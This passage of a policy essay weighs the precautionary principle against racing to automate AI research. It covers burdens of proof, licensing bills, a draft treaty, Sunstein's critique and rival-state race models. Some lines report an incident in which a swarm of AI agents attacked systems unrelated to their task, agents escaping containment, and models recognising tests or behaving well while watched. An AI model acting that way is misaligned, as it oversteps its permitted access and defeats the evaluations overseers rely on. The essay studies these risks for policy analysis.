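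The word "threat" is as unclear here as in the Rio Declaration. Turner and Hartzell add that intuitions about harm are a poor guide, since people long believed that forest fires always damage the environment and ecologists now disagree. Precise legal definitions can take years to write. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) observes that four years after the United States passed a law on reporting cyber incidents, a reportable "critical" incident still had no settled definition. An AI rule that depended on the term "critical safety incident" could face the same delay while the technology advanced.

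Turner and Hartzell distinguish precautions that involve abstaining from an activity, preventing the harm, mitigating it and repairing it afterwards. For AI research automation, abstaining means a halt. Prevention might mean denying agents access to the systems that train their successors, and mitigation might mean isolating a research cluster so that a misbehaving agent can do less damage. Repair, such as a compensation fund, suits fraud or a cyberattack but is useless after loss of control. The statement doesn't specify which of these is enough, and it sets no upper limit, since a further safeguard is nearly always possible. Requiring "cost-effective" measures would set a limit, but it would also bring back the economic analysis that many supporters of precaution wanted to avoid.

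Weak evidence also makes it hard to choose an effective precaution. If scientists don't know how automation would lead to loss of control, they can't say with much confidence whether isolating a cluster would prevent it. This favours blunt measures such as a halt, which works against more of the possible mechanisms than a narrow safeguard does. But a halt is also the measure that most needs good evidence to justify its drawbacks.

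Turner and Hartzell conclude that the principle can express shared commitments but fails as a rule for decisions. That is a fair criticism of the Wingspread sentence on its own, but it is less damaging to a law that appoints someone to fill in the details, as many safety laws do. Decisions under such a law depend mostly on those details, however, so two people who both support "proof of safety" may disagree about almost every actual case.

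### What a developer would have to show

A developer can most easily argue that its present systems are too weak to cause loss of control. METR accepted something close to this for Anthropic's mid-July 2026 models, so a state with a moderate standard might have let the company use them for research. The argument becomes harder to make as the models improve.

Once a system is capable enough to be dangerous, its developer has to show that it is well behaved or that people can contain it. Current methods don't support a strong claim of either kind. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned of extinction from AI, write in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) that nobody can say with any certainty how a model would act in situations unlike its training.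 Tests help less when models can recognise them, and the International AI Safety Report found that models increasingly do.

Automating AI research makes safety even harder to prove, because the main danger lies in later systems. A developer could show that today's agents are safe to run and still know little about the models those agents will help build. To permit the whole process, a regulator would need evidence that safety methods will keep working through several generations of models, but OpenAI has said it cannot assume they will keep pace. As of December 2026, no developer could meet a high standard of proof for the whole process.

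### Proposals that put the burden on developers

The October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, organised by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, is the plainest example of the strong version's structure. Tens of thousands of people signed its call to prohibit the development of superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it "safely and controllably" and there is "strong public buy-in". The first condition sets a burden of proof and makes scientists the judges. The second doesn't require proof, since the public could refuse a system that every expert considered safe. The statement doesn't mention AI research automation, and signers could disagree about whether automation is already part of developing superintelligence.

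The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, published the following month, shows how states might enforce such a prohibition. A coalition led by the United States and China would forbid any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. The upper limit is low enough to rule out training a model like China's DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, which by the draft's figures took about four times as much computation. People could keep using existing models, but large groups of AI chips would have to be in monitored facilities.

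The draft also restricts research that advances general AI capabilities, because better algorithms would otherwise make a limit on computation ineffective. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a training run that needs 10²⁵ operations today would need fewer than 10²⁴ in a little over two years. Inspectors would interview researchers, protect whistleblowers and check that permitted runs use only approved methods.

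The exact conditions for lifting the restrictions remain open to negotiation, but Scher and colleagues suggest they may include an alignment field with "a years-long track record" of solving its problems, a consensus that methods for aligning superintelligence work, strong controls on misuse and proliferation, and a cautious, globally monitored project. They expect the halt could last decades. They meant the halt to start before AI could substantially automate its own development, because after that point states would have to control the use of existing models as well as the training of new ones. Companies now have agents that do a large share of research tasks, so a treaty signed today would probably need those more invasive controls.

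Senator Adam Schiff of California introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December 2026, according to Targeted News Service. The bill sets a narrower condition, requiring developers to get approval before they release an advanced model. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes this as a full licensing regime under a new regulator in the Commerce Department, with independent verification organisations evaluating the models. How strict the bill is will depend on what evidence the regulator accepts as sufficient. In September, Schiff had argued in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) that voluntary commitments were not enough, while warning against rules that lock in monopolies or cede ground to China.

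Requiring a licence to release a model affects the automation of AI research only indirectly, because that automation happens inside AI companies, which can use a model internally for months before applying to sell it. Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the current bills in Congress. It would require models to be tested before internal use as well as before release.

Other proposals resemble the MONITOR Act but do not shift the burden of proof to the developer. According to the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, the original version of the FRONTIER Act has the government set the acceptable level of risk and independent verifiers test the models. If a verifier finds a product too dangerous, an attorney general has to go to court. The Institute for Security and Technology examined a framework that requires a federal evaluation before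 release but gives the evaluator no power to block it, and lets the developer go ahead if the evaluation misses a deadline. A slow or understaffed agency would therefore lead to release rather than the delay it would cause under a licensing regime.

The United States may already have licensing in practice, but without the public standard that would make it a burden of proof. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes how the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two Anthropic models in June 2026, which removed them from public access. Two weeks later OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and in July the government cleared a wider release. The administration called its framework voluntary and did not publish it. Developers therefore know they must satisfy officials but not how, and outsiders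 can't tell whether a refusal is based on danger or politics.

### Whether anyone could meet the burden

Critics of the strong version argue that nobody can prove an activity safe. However many tests a system passes, it might fail the next one, and someone can always demand proof against a danger that nobody has yet examined. In *Searching for Safety* (1988), the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued that people learn what is dangerous largely by trying things and correcting their mistakes, so a rule that forbids any trial without a prior guarantee against error prevents people from learning how to make later trials safer.

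The draft agreement's own account of the problem leaves it open to this objection. Scher and colleagues expect the hardest alignment problems to appear only in systems so advanced that humanity could not recover from a failure. During a halt, researchers would work on weaker systems, so their track record would cover the easier problems. Someone would still have to judge whether methods that work on those systems will work on superintelligence, and a cautious scientist could always say no. Some critics would instead use automated researchers to speed up alignment work. Scher and colleagues reply that early systems may be unable to solve the problems quickly, and that people would first need reason to trust those systems or to believe they could get useful work from untrustworthy ones.

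If nobody can meet the burden of proof, the strong version amounts to a permanent ban, and its supporters ought to defend it as one. Some do favour a ban. *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) describes legislation that would prohibit superintelligence permanently, even if it were later proved safe. The Statement on Superintelligence differs from such a ban only if evidence could eventually satisfy its condition.

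Defenders of licensing reply that some industries already meet a burden of this kind. Sexton (2026), in *Check Before Launch*, argues for mandatory vetting of frontier AI because the United States has long regulated products before release when they broadly affect health and safety. The best-known case is medicine, where a manufacturer has to show that a drug is safe and effective before selling it, usually through trials that begin with a few dozen people and end with hundreds or thousands. Regulators approve drugs with serious known side effects if the benefits outweigh the risks for a particular use, and they can withdraw a drug later.

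Aircraft safety rules deal more directly with rare disasters. American and European regulators require catastrophic failures to be "extremely improbable", which they interpret as roughly one per billion flight hours. Nobody can test an aircraft for a billion hours, which is about 114,000 years. Manufacturers instead test components, work out how failures could combine, and add backups so that no single failure destroys the aircraft. This approach counters the claim that proof of safety would require an endless series of successful trials.

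The analogy with aircraft certification shows that a burden of proof can be met in some fields, but not that AI developers can meet one yet. Engineers can calculate how an aircraft might fail because they designed its parts and understand the physics. An AI model gets its behaviour from training, in ways its developers can't fully trace. Backups help only if they fail independently, and two copies of one model may make the same mistake. Licensing also depends on being able to correct errors. After two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, American regulators, who had certified the aircraft, grounded it for 20 months. No regulator could similarly withdraw an AI system that was already out of human control.

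Regulators could make the burden more realistic by licensing AI research automation in stages, as in drug trials. They could first allow agents to run experiments that people choose and check, then let them choose experiments on small models, and require evidence from each stage before permitting the next. Every stage would still be a trial, so the learning Wildavsky describes could continue. The method would fail if the danger appeared suddenly at a late stage, or if the agents behaved well in the early stages because they recognised that they were being tested.

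### What the strong version recommends in the example table

If the standard of proof is high, the strong version rules out continuing automation, since no developer can show that it is safe. It also rules out restricting automation only if rivals verifiably do the same, because a state with that policy would resume automation without proof of safety when its rivals race. Unilateral restriction is the only option that complies in all four columns.

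That result is awkward because restricting alone never scores higher than restricting conditionally, and it scores 60 points lower where automation is safe and rivals race. On the table's assumptions, a state that follows the strong version by itself risks that loss and gains no protection in return. A defender could reply that one state's restraint might persuade its rivals to restrict too, which the table doesn't account for.

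The draft agreement avoids much of this difficulty by putting the same burden on every state's developers and verifying that they comply. If it works, the world is in one of the columns where rivals match restraint. A state that restricts its own developers alone has no assurance that rivals will do the same. A rival's dominance is also a threat of harm under the Wingspread statement, so precautions should be taken against the restriction too. Sunstein's objection that strong precaution forbids every option starts from this conflict.

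## Sunstein's objection that strong precaution forbids every option

The conflict between guarding against AI and guarding against a rival is an instance of a general problem. Sunstein, in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), argued that the strong version fails because it gives no guidance at all, which is a different complaint from saying that it is too cautious. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

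1. The strong version forbids any step that may cause harm.
2. Every step open to a government may cause harm, whether it regulates strictly, regulates lightly or does nothing.
3. Therefore, the strong version forbids every step.

The version of the principle that Sunstein attacks requires a government to regulate anything that might endanger people or the environment, however speculative the evidence and however high the cost. The risk needs only minimal scientific plausibility, though one eccentric's worry is not enough. If every option carries such a risk, nobody can obey the principle, because it also forbids doing nothing. Sunstein (2008), in *Precautions & nature*, called such a principle incoherent because "it condemns the very steps that it requires".

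The objection does not support letting AI research automation continue, since the second premise covers inaction too. Sunstein also rejects Wildavsky's alternative, a principle of "resilience" that relies on nature and society to absorb shocks. Many systems are not resilient, so following that principle would sometimes lead to deadly mistakes.

### Arsenic in drinking water

One of Sunstein's cases is the 2001 American dispute over arsenic in drinking water. The existing standard allowed 50 parts per billion, and the Clinton administration had sought to cut this to 10. Scientists disagreed about how dangerous such low levels were. The stricter standard might have saved anywhere from five to 112 lives a year, and it would have cost more than $200 million a year.

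The stricter standard could also have killed people, even though it looks like the precautionary choice. The head of the Environmental Protection Agency said that the cost of removing arsenic had already forced some water companies to close. Their customers then dug private wells, where the water was even worse. The expense may also cause deaths by making people poorer. Sunstein cites two estimates, one death for every $7.25 million of regulatory spending and one for every $15 million. At those rates, spending $200 million would cause about 28 or 13 deaths. A standard that saved 112 people would still be well worth having, but one that saved five might kill more people than it saved.

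Sunstein endorses neither estimate, and some economists think the effect is unlikely. But the strong version of the principle does not require proof, so if a plausible suspicion of harm is enough to count against the old standard, it is also enough to count against the new one.

Regulation can also do harm by withholding a benefit. Sunstein's example is "drug lag", where long testing protects patients from dangerous medicines but also keeps good medicines from patients who need them. Officials can call either strict or lax testing precautionary, depending on which patients they have in mind.

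### Why people find the principle useful

Sunstein argues that the strong version gives no guidance, and that many people think it does because they apply it to only some of the dangers they face. He describes five mechanisms that determine which dangers they notice.

Loss aversion means that people mind a loss more than they welcome an equal gain. In experiments, people who already owned a coffee mug valued it far more than people who did not. Similarly, people see a new drug's side effects as losses, but see the lives it would have saved as forgone gains. Loss aversion often accompanies a belief that nature is benign, which leads people to think that danger comes mainly from human intervention. The public tends to trust natural chemicals more than synthetic ones, but in one survey 85% of toxicologists disagreed that natural chemicals are generally less harmful.

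The availability heuristic is the habit of judging a danger by how easily examples come to mind. The accident at Three Mile Island made many Americans wary of nuclear power. France relied heavily on nuclear power without a comparable accident and had no strong movement to ban it.

Probability neglect is the tendency to focus on how bad an outcome would be and give little weight to its likelihood. In an experiment Sunstein describes, the psychologists Rottenstreich and Hsee asked people what they would pay to avoid a possible $20 penalty. The median answer was $1 when the chance of the penalty was 1% and $18 when it was 99%. For a painful but harmless electric shock, the medians at the same odds were $7 and $10, so people were much less sensitive to the odds when the outcome was more frightening.

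Sunstein considers the last mechanism, system neglect, the broadest. It occurs when people fix one problem without seeing what the remedy does elsewhere. The German psychologist Dietrich Dörner asked participants to improve life in a simulated region, and many, including highly educated ones, caused disasters. Some, for example, added cattle without foreseeing overgrazing. Parents in New York City behaved similarly when they demanded the removal of asbestos from schools, although experts thought the risk very small. They changed their minds when the work closed the schools for weeks.

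These mechanisms support neither premise of the argument. They explain how people could overlook a contradiction, but if there is no contradiction, people may find the principle useful because it is useful. Sunstein accepts that people also have biases against caution, such as neglecting distant dangers and tending to be too optimistic, so a principle slanted towards caution may sometimes correct their judgement. He thinks this defence fails when health or the environment is at stake on both sides.

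Clarke (2009), in *New Technologies, Common Sense and the Paradoxical Precautionary Principle*, adds a non-psychological explanation for why people miss the contradiction. People usually apply a precautionary principle to one proposed activity instead of comparing several courses of action, so they notice the contradiction only if they think to apply the principle to the precaution as well.

Clarke also considers an argument from common sense by the philosopher Per Sandin. A hiker refuses to drink from a mountain stream because a dead reindeer might be lying upstream. The hiker reasons precautionarily without being paralysed, so Sandin hopes the principle can avoid paralysis too. Clarke replies that the hiker may be unconsciously weighing thirst against the risk of poisoning, and would drink if dehydration became dangerous. If so, everyday caution is closer to cost-benefit analysis than it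 appears. Clarke admits that psychologists have not settled the question.

### Which harms trigger the principle

Alan Randall, an economist who defends precaution, disputes Sunstein's first premise. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Randall argued in 2011 that Sunstein tacitly assumes that any risk triggers the principle and that the dangers of action and inaction are typically equal. Most versions of the principle require a severe danger, so the version Sunstein criticizes is unusual.

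Randall is right about most formulations, but many of them, including Rio's Principle 15, are weak versions that Sunstein exempts from the objection. The Wingspread statement has no severity requirement, but other strong versions do. For example, a 1994 European conference on the state of the seas declared that if an activity's worst case is serious enough, "even a small amount of doubt" about its safety is sufficient to stop it.

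A severity requirement resolves conflicts between a serious danger and a trivial one. It does not help with arsenic, where people might die under either standard. It also does not help with nuclear power, because a reactor could have a catastrophic accident, but a ban could lead a country to burn more coal and worsen global warming. The requirement prevents paralysis only when at least one option carries no serious danger.

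The first premise also depends on the standard of proof. Clarke notes that the Wingspread burden could mean showing that an activity's likely benefits exceed its costs, or showing that it carries no risk of serious harm. Under the first reading, the principle gives guidance only by becoming a form of cost-benefit analysis, and under the second it forbids nearly everything. An intermediate standard might require evidence that the chance of loss of control is below 1%. A consistent state would then have to ask supporters of a halt for similar evidence that a halt would not lead to disaster. If neither side can supply that evidence, the principle again forbids both options.

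When Sunstein quotes the Wingspread statement, he leaves out a passage that, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, also requires "an examination of the full range of alternatives, including no action". The statement's drafters evidently expected officials to compare options rather than judge each activity in isolation. This makes the strong version more sensible than Sunstein's summary suggests, but the passage gives no rule for choosing between options that both threaten harm.

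### Unequal dangers

Randall also argues that the dangers of acting and of not acting are rarely the same size. The encyclopedia supports this with the European case studies of late action that Steel also uses. If one danger is plainly larger, a state can guard against it and accept the other.

Randall, in *Risk and Precaution* (2011), gives a reason to expect that early action will often be the less dangerous course. Before a company releases a new substance, people can test it in confinement and stop it cheaply. Once it is in ordinary commercial use, removing it costs far more and achieves less. Manufacturers kept making PCBs, a group of industrial chemicals, until the 1970s, although there had been evidence since the 1930s that PCBs were toxic. The United States has since spent more than $50 billion cleaning up contaminated sites.

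Agents already do a large share of the work at leading companies, so halting the automation of AI research today would disrupt much more than it would have a few years ago. Randall's argument for acting first applies better to more autonomous research, in which AI also chooses the questions, because that is still at an early stage.

Sunstein's argument still holds when the dangers are unequal. The strong version forbids any step that may do harm, even if every alternative may do more. A state that compares two dangers and guards against the larger has adopted a different principle. Sunstein welcomes this change and thinks aggressive controls on greenhouse gases may well be justified. But Sunstein also thinks the amended principle loses much of what made it distinctive and comes to resemble a weighing of health benefits against health harms.

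Randall's reply therefore successfully defends a form of precaution, but not the one Sunstein attacked. Randall accepts that a precaution should not raise the overall level of threat. To apply that test to AI, a state needs at least a rough estimate of each danger's size and likelihood, and people who disagree about restriction disagree about those estimates.

### The duty not to harm

A government might also treat two dangers differently because it would be more responsible for one than for the other. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Stephen John argued in 2007 that a government's obligation not to harm its population overrides its weaker obligation to do good. Suppose a regulator can approve a drug that will kill a hundred people or reject one that would have saved a hundred. Each decision leads to a hundred deaths, but on John's view approving the dangerous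 drug is worse, because rejecting the useful one only fails to provide a benefit. If the precautionary principle forbids harming people but not failing to help them, drug lag no longer counts against strict testing, and the second premise is false in such cases.

The difficulty is deciding which deaths the state has caused. A regulator who approves a drug does not make or prescribe it, but one who bans a drug stops a willing company from treating willing patients, which seems closer to blocking a rescue than to declining to carry one out. The same problem arises with AI. If a state permits automation and a company loses control of its systems, the company arguably did the harm and the state allowed it, but if a state prevents a company from developing a medicine, the state itself has intervened.

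John later took a more cautious view of this line. *In Defence of Bad Science and Irrational Policies* (John 2010) called any simple distinction between doing and allowing environmental harm untenable, but argued that an account of equity could preserve the distinction's appeal. The account builds on the philosopher James Lenman's principle that anyone who imposes risks on a population should be able to satisfy each member that they took reasonable precautions against that person coming to harm. This principle favours caution where companies profit from automation and everyone shares the danger. But a patient whose treatment is delayed by a cap could ask the state for the same assurance.

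A stricter rule is not always fairer, either. Sunstein cites European limits on aflatoxin, a carcinogen that occurs naturally in some foods. The limits were projected to prevent one death a year in the European Union, while World Bank economists estimated that they would cut African exports of cereals, dried fruits and nuts to the Union by 64%.

Clarke examined a similar appeal to duties by John Weckert and Jim Moor, who argue that it resolves the paradox. They distinguish negative duties not to harm, positive duties to do good, and intermediate duties to avert harm that one's own past conduct may cause. When precaution would require conflicting actions, they say a government should follow the more stringent duty.

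One of Clarke's two objections is that the conflicting duties may be of the same type, in which case the ranking cannot decide between them. The United States has contributed heavily to climate change, so it has an intermediate duty to cut its emissions. But if the cuts caused economic hardship and then massive unrest, the government would be partly responsible for that too, which gives it an intermediate duty not to make them.

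Clarke's other objection is that a negative duty does not always outweigh a positive one. Suppose a passer-by is about to set off a bomb by accident, and the only way to stop him is to knock him out with a rock. It seems right to throw the rock, although this harms an innocent person. Officials therefore have to judge how much each duty matters in a given case, and they will often disagree.

Both of Clarke's objections apply to John's 2007 argument, although Clarke was not replying to John. The first is especially relevant to rival states, because protecting citizens from foreign domination is one of a government's most basic duties and is hard to dismiss as merely a duty to provide benefits. A government that left its citizens exposed by restricting its own companies might be as responsible for the result as one that had encouraged those companies to automate.

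### The harms of restricting AI research

Restriction could delay medicines that faster AI progress would have produced, much as slow approval delays drugs. A company facing a strict cap might also relocate to a country without inspectors or describe automated research as something else, so the state would know less about the most dangerous work. This resembles the arsenic case, in which people left a regulated water supply for worse wells. Restriction could also let a rival state become dominant, a conflict like the one in Sunstein's example of naval exercises and marine mammals.

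If every harm counts, the strong version forbids all three options in the example table. Continuing may lead to loss of control. Both kinds of restriction may delay medicines, and restricting alone may also let a rival become dominant.

Raising the harm condition to "serious" harm would not solve the problem of delayed medicine, because people would die while waiting. If the condition is limited to catastrophes, meaning outcomes from which a society could never recover, delay is no longer a reason to forbid restriction, though the deaths would still count against restriction. Hidden research still matters because it could also lead to loss of control. Whether a rival's dominance counts as a catastrophe depends on how long it would last and how bad life under it would be.

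In the table's last column, where automation is dangerous and rivals race, all three options score 0. A principle that forbade any option that could end in loss of control would therefore forbid all three. A more sensible principle would count only catastrophes that another choice would have prevented. No choice prevents the catastrophe in the last column, so that column would not count.

With this adjustment, a principle that counts only loss of control as a catastrophe permits restricting alone or conditionally, which both score 70 in a column where continuing scores 0, and forbids continuing. If a rival's dominance also counts as a catastrophe, the principle also forbids restricting alone, which scores 20 where the other options score 80 and 90. It then permits only conditional restriction, which scores at least 70 in each of the three remaining columns. The Wingspread burden of proof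 would still rule that option out, but the adjusted principle does not require proof where the state's restraint could not prevent the disaster.

In the table, the adjusted principle avoids paralysis only because verification is always accurate. If a rival could fake compliance and continue in secret, the conditional option might also end in the rival's dominance. All three options would then threaten a catastrophe that another choice could have prevented, and Sunstein's argument would apply again, with "catastrophe" in place of "harm" in both premises.

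Better inspection would make successful cheating less likely, but that makes no difference under a principle that ignores probability. A stricter evidence condition might help by excluding secret cheating on a scale that nobody has good reason to expect. How much it excludes depends on how close rivals are and how well inspectors can see their work.

### Fear of AI and fear of rivals

Sunstein's psychological account fits fear of rivals at least as well as it fits fear of AI, although opponents of restriction could use it to dismiss fear of AI as a bias towards vivid and unfamiliar dangers. The New Republic's *Your Money or Your Life*, written during George W. Bush's presidency, described American policy on terrorism as a version of the precautionary principle, because the country spent heavily on dangers that nobody could establish with certainty. It added that Bush's doctrine of "preemptive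 war" could be understood in the same way. Meanwhile, American regulators were increasingly insisting on cost-benefit analysis for environmental questions.

Loss aversion can increase either fear. A country that leads in AI may see a shrinking lead as a loss, and pay less attention to the safety that both sides would gain from restraint. People who fear loss of control may focus on protecting the control they now have over technology, and undervalue medicines that do not yet exist. The belief that nature is benign has less to do with either fear, although some supporters of a halt may assume too easily that the world is safe without more advanced AI.

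The effect of availability is harder to predict. Wars and arms races give many real examples of what rivals can do. Nobody has seen a full loss of control over AI, but films and recent reports of agents escaping containment make it easy to imagine. Sunstein notes that people often most fear dangers that are new but easy to call to mind, which describes AI well.

Security threats can also cause probability neglect. In one study that Sunstein cites, people were willing to pay more for flight insurance against terrorism than for insurance against all causes, which include terrorism. A government may make the same mistake by thinking only about how terrible a rival's victory would be, and not how likely it is.

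System neglect is a problem for both camps. Supporters of restriction may forget that research can move abroad, and supporters of a race may forget that rivals will speed up in response. None of these experiments tested attitudes to AI, and a danger can be real even if people fear it for bad reasons. The mechanisms are more useful for checking what each camp may be overlooking than for judging which danger is greater.

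The participants who did well in Dörner's simulations either took small, reversible steps or saw the full set of effects at once. Since nobody can foresee all the effects of automating AI research, small steps are the more realistic course. Sunstein similarly suggests that the weak version should match the response to the evidence. Weak evidence of harm might justify only more research, stronger evidence might justify public disclosure, and still stronger evidence might justify controls. For AI, the middle step would be a reporting rule, which a state could adopt without giving a rival much of an advantage. Controls are harder to fit into this scheme because evidence of danger from AI and evidence of a rival's progress may both grow. The first supports slowing down and the second supports speeding up, so the state still has to weigh them.

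## The risk that restriction lets rival states pull ahead

The argument that a state would lose out by restricting AI research automation has four steps:

1. Restriction slows the state that adopts it.
2. Its rivals do not slow down.
3. They overtake it.
4. Their lead causes grave harm.

The harm occurs only if all four are true. If each had an 80% chance, given the ones before it, the chance of the harm would be about 41%. The chances also depend on the restriction. A country may not lose its lead over a short delay, but the delay may also give safety researchers too little time to achieve anything. In the current debate, the state considering restriction is usually the United States and the rival is China.

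### Amodei's proposal to slow down without stopping

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants slower progress but accepts much of the argument about rivals. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. The second was the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the internet through a lasting network of hijacked computers.

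Amodei's September essay set out a plan for "pacing". *How to pace the US frontier*, from the AI forecasting group AI Futures Project, defines pacing as controlling when developers in a given jurisdiction build AI above a certain capability level. Under Amodei's plan, each company would give outside evaluators roughly the access its employees have. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult. Democratic governments would also try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei thought that an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the danger, and that coordinated pacing would not sacrifice America's lead.

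Leaders at OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed with him within a day, according to Martin's analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*. Martin compares the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides would gain from holding back but neither wants to do so alone. Investors add to the pressure, and AI stocks fell in the week of the announcements. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the July letter asking for the capacity to pace automated research, wrote that countries face the same pressure as companies.

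In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei rejected a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He instead proposed a speed limit, under which a company that trained a significantly more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the capabilities of later models. He also wanted the United States to seek to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls.

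Anthropic took some steps on its own. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reported that the company was delaying its next model's training by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Amodei said no particular incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capability research.

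### How much a restriction would slow the leader

*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives the AI Futures Project's estimate that Anthropic's decision to delay a training run by six weeks would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The company delayed one training run, but its other research continued. Lifland thinks the model behind the estimate slightly understates the effect.

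Waiting periods have a larger effect because they apply to every new model. Lifland estimates that a 14-day wait throughout the period of rapid progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These are medians of wide ranges, and Lifland generously assumes that the longer rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model.

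*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's forecasting model and gets similar results for superintelligence. In the forecast, a 14-day wait delays it by 37 days. The effects are modest because researchers waiting for a new AI model can keep using the best one they have already deployed, which is only slightly worse.

*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A delay of two or three days uses up almost none of that lead, but a delay of 126 days would use up between a third and two-thirds of it if China did not slow down at all.

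The argument about rivals is therefore a weak objection to what Anthropic has done so far and a stronger one to what Amodei wants the law to require. Critics who fear loss of control complain instead that Anthropic has promised too little. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) compares the 14-day promise to slowing from 90 km/h to 85 while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon.

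### Whether rivals would slow down too

There is little evidence that China would match American restraint. Amodei's second essay welcomed White House steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline could help each government learn of an accident in the other country, but it does not commit either to slow down. A summary on the website of Shanghai's Fudan University describes a proposal for a verified pause by leading laboratories in several countries, on the grounds that one laboratory stopping alone would achieve much less. Interest at a Chinese university is weak evidence of what the Chinese government would do.

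China's response may also depend on what the United States does first. Lifland proposes that the United States unilaterally pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China's leaders were determined to race, the United States would resume, as slowly as it could without losing. The United States would give up part of its lead to find out whether a deal is possible, which makes sense only if the pause improves the chance of a deal enough to justify the lost time.

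Export controls lengthen the American lead, and so the time available for a pause, but China may doubt an appeal for joint restraint from a country that is also trying to hold it back. The United States might instead be able to use the controls in bargaining. Amodei wants both coordination and controls, so his plan depends on China accepting safety measures while it remains at a disadvantage.

### Why shared danger may not stop a race

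Two governments might be expected to hold back if both believed that advanced AI could destroy them. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, uses a mathematical model to argue that they might race anyway. Two states compete to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can perform all human cognitive tasks. The state that deploys first is the leader, and it pays a cost *I*. With probability π, the AGI is aligned and produces a prize worth *V*, of which the follower gets a share *S*. Otherwise there is a catastrophe that costs each state *D*. The expected payoffs are:

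- Leader: (1 − *S*)π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*
- Follower: *S*π*V* − (1 − π)*D*

The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − π)*D*, appears in both payoffs, so it cancels out when a state compares leading with following. As long as the follower's share, *S*, is below half, a state prefers to lead whenever *V* is greater than *I* / [(1 − 2*S*)π], however large the catastrophe would be.

Tan's argument is algebraic, but invented numbers can illustrate it. Suppose the chance of alignment is 80%, deployment costs 10, and a catastrophe does 200 in damage to each state. If the AI is aligned, the first state to deploy gets the whole prize, worth 50. The leader then expects 40 − 40 − 10 = −10, and the follower expects −40. Both states would prefer that neither deployed, since each would then get 0. But a state that expects its rival to deploy will try to deploy first, because −10 is better than −40. If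 the catastrophe were twice as damaging, the payoffs would be −50 and −80, and leading would still be better by 30.

Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the range of prizes at which states deploy even though they expect a loss. In the example, a state would rather lead than follow once the prize exceeds 12.5, but the leader expects to gain from deploying only if the prize exceeds 62.5, so the region runs from 12.5 to 62.5. Doubling the loss from a catastrophe raises the upper limit to 112.5 and leaves the lower limit unchanged, so a worse catastrophe widens the region.

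The result depends on what a state thinks will happen if it holds back. In Tan's model, the rival deploys instead, with the same chance of catastrophe, so holding back offers no protection. Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, where a state that does not strike first can expect to survive, and the prospect of a more destructive war makes it more cautious. Tan also discusses a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which states choose whether to cooperate before the race begins, and mutual restraint is stable if the expected harm from misalignment exceeds the advantage of going first. With the numbers above, a state that trusts its rival to wait expects −10 from deploying and 0 from waiting, so it waits too.

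The two models differ mainly on whether the United States and China can still make credible offers of restraint. Tan assumes that the rival will accelerate by default because the race is already under way. That describes the companies' behaviour reasonably well, but the race can still slow down if each side can check what the other is doing.

States may also disagree about whose AI is safer. A state that trusts its own developers more has an extra reason to go first, which Tan calls the "saviour premium". In the example, a state that puts its own chance of alignment at 80% and its rival's at 70% would deploy even an AGI that was worth nothing, because the expected value of deploying is −50 and that of letting the rival deploy is −60. Tan finds versions of this reasoning in statements by the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI.

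Under the same formula, waiting can be the better choice. If one state's restraint allowed a less hurried rival to do more safety research, the rival's chance of alignment would rise, and the size of the catastrophe would matter again. With the original prize of 50, waiting is better once the rival's chance of alignment exceeds 95%.

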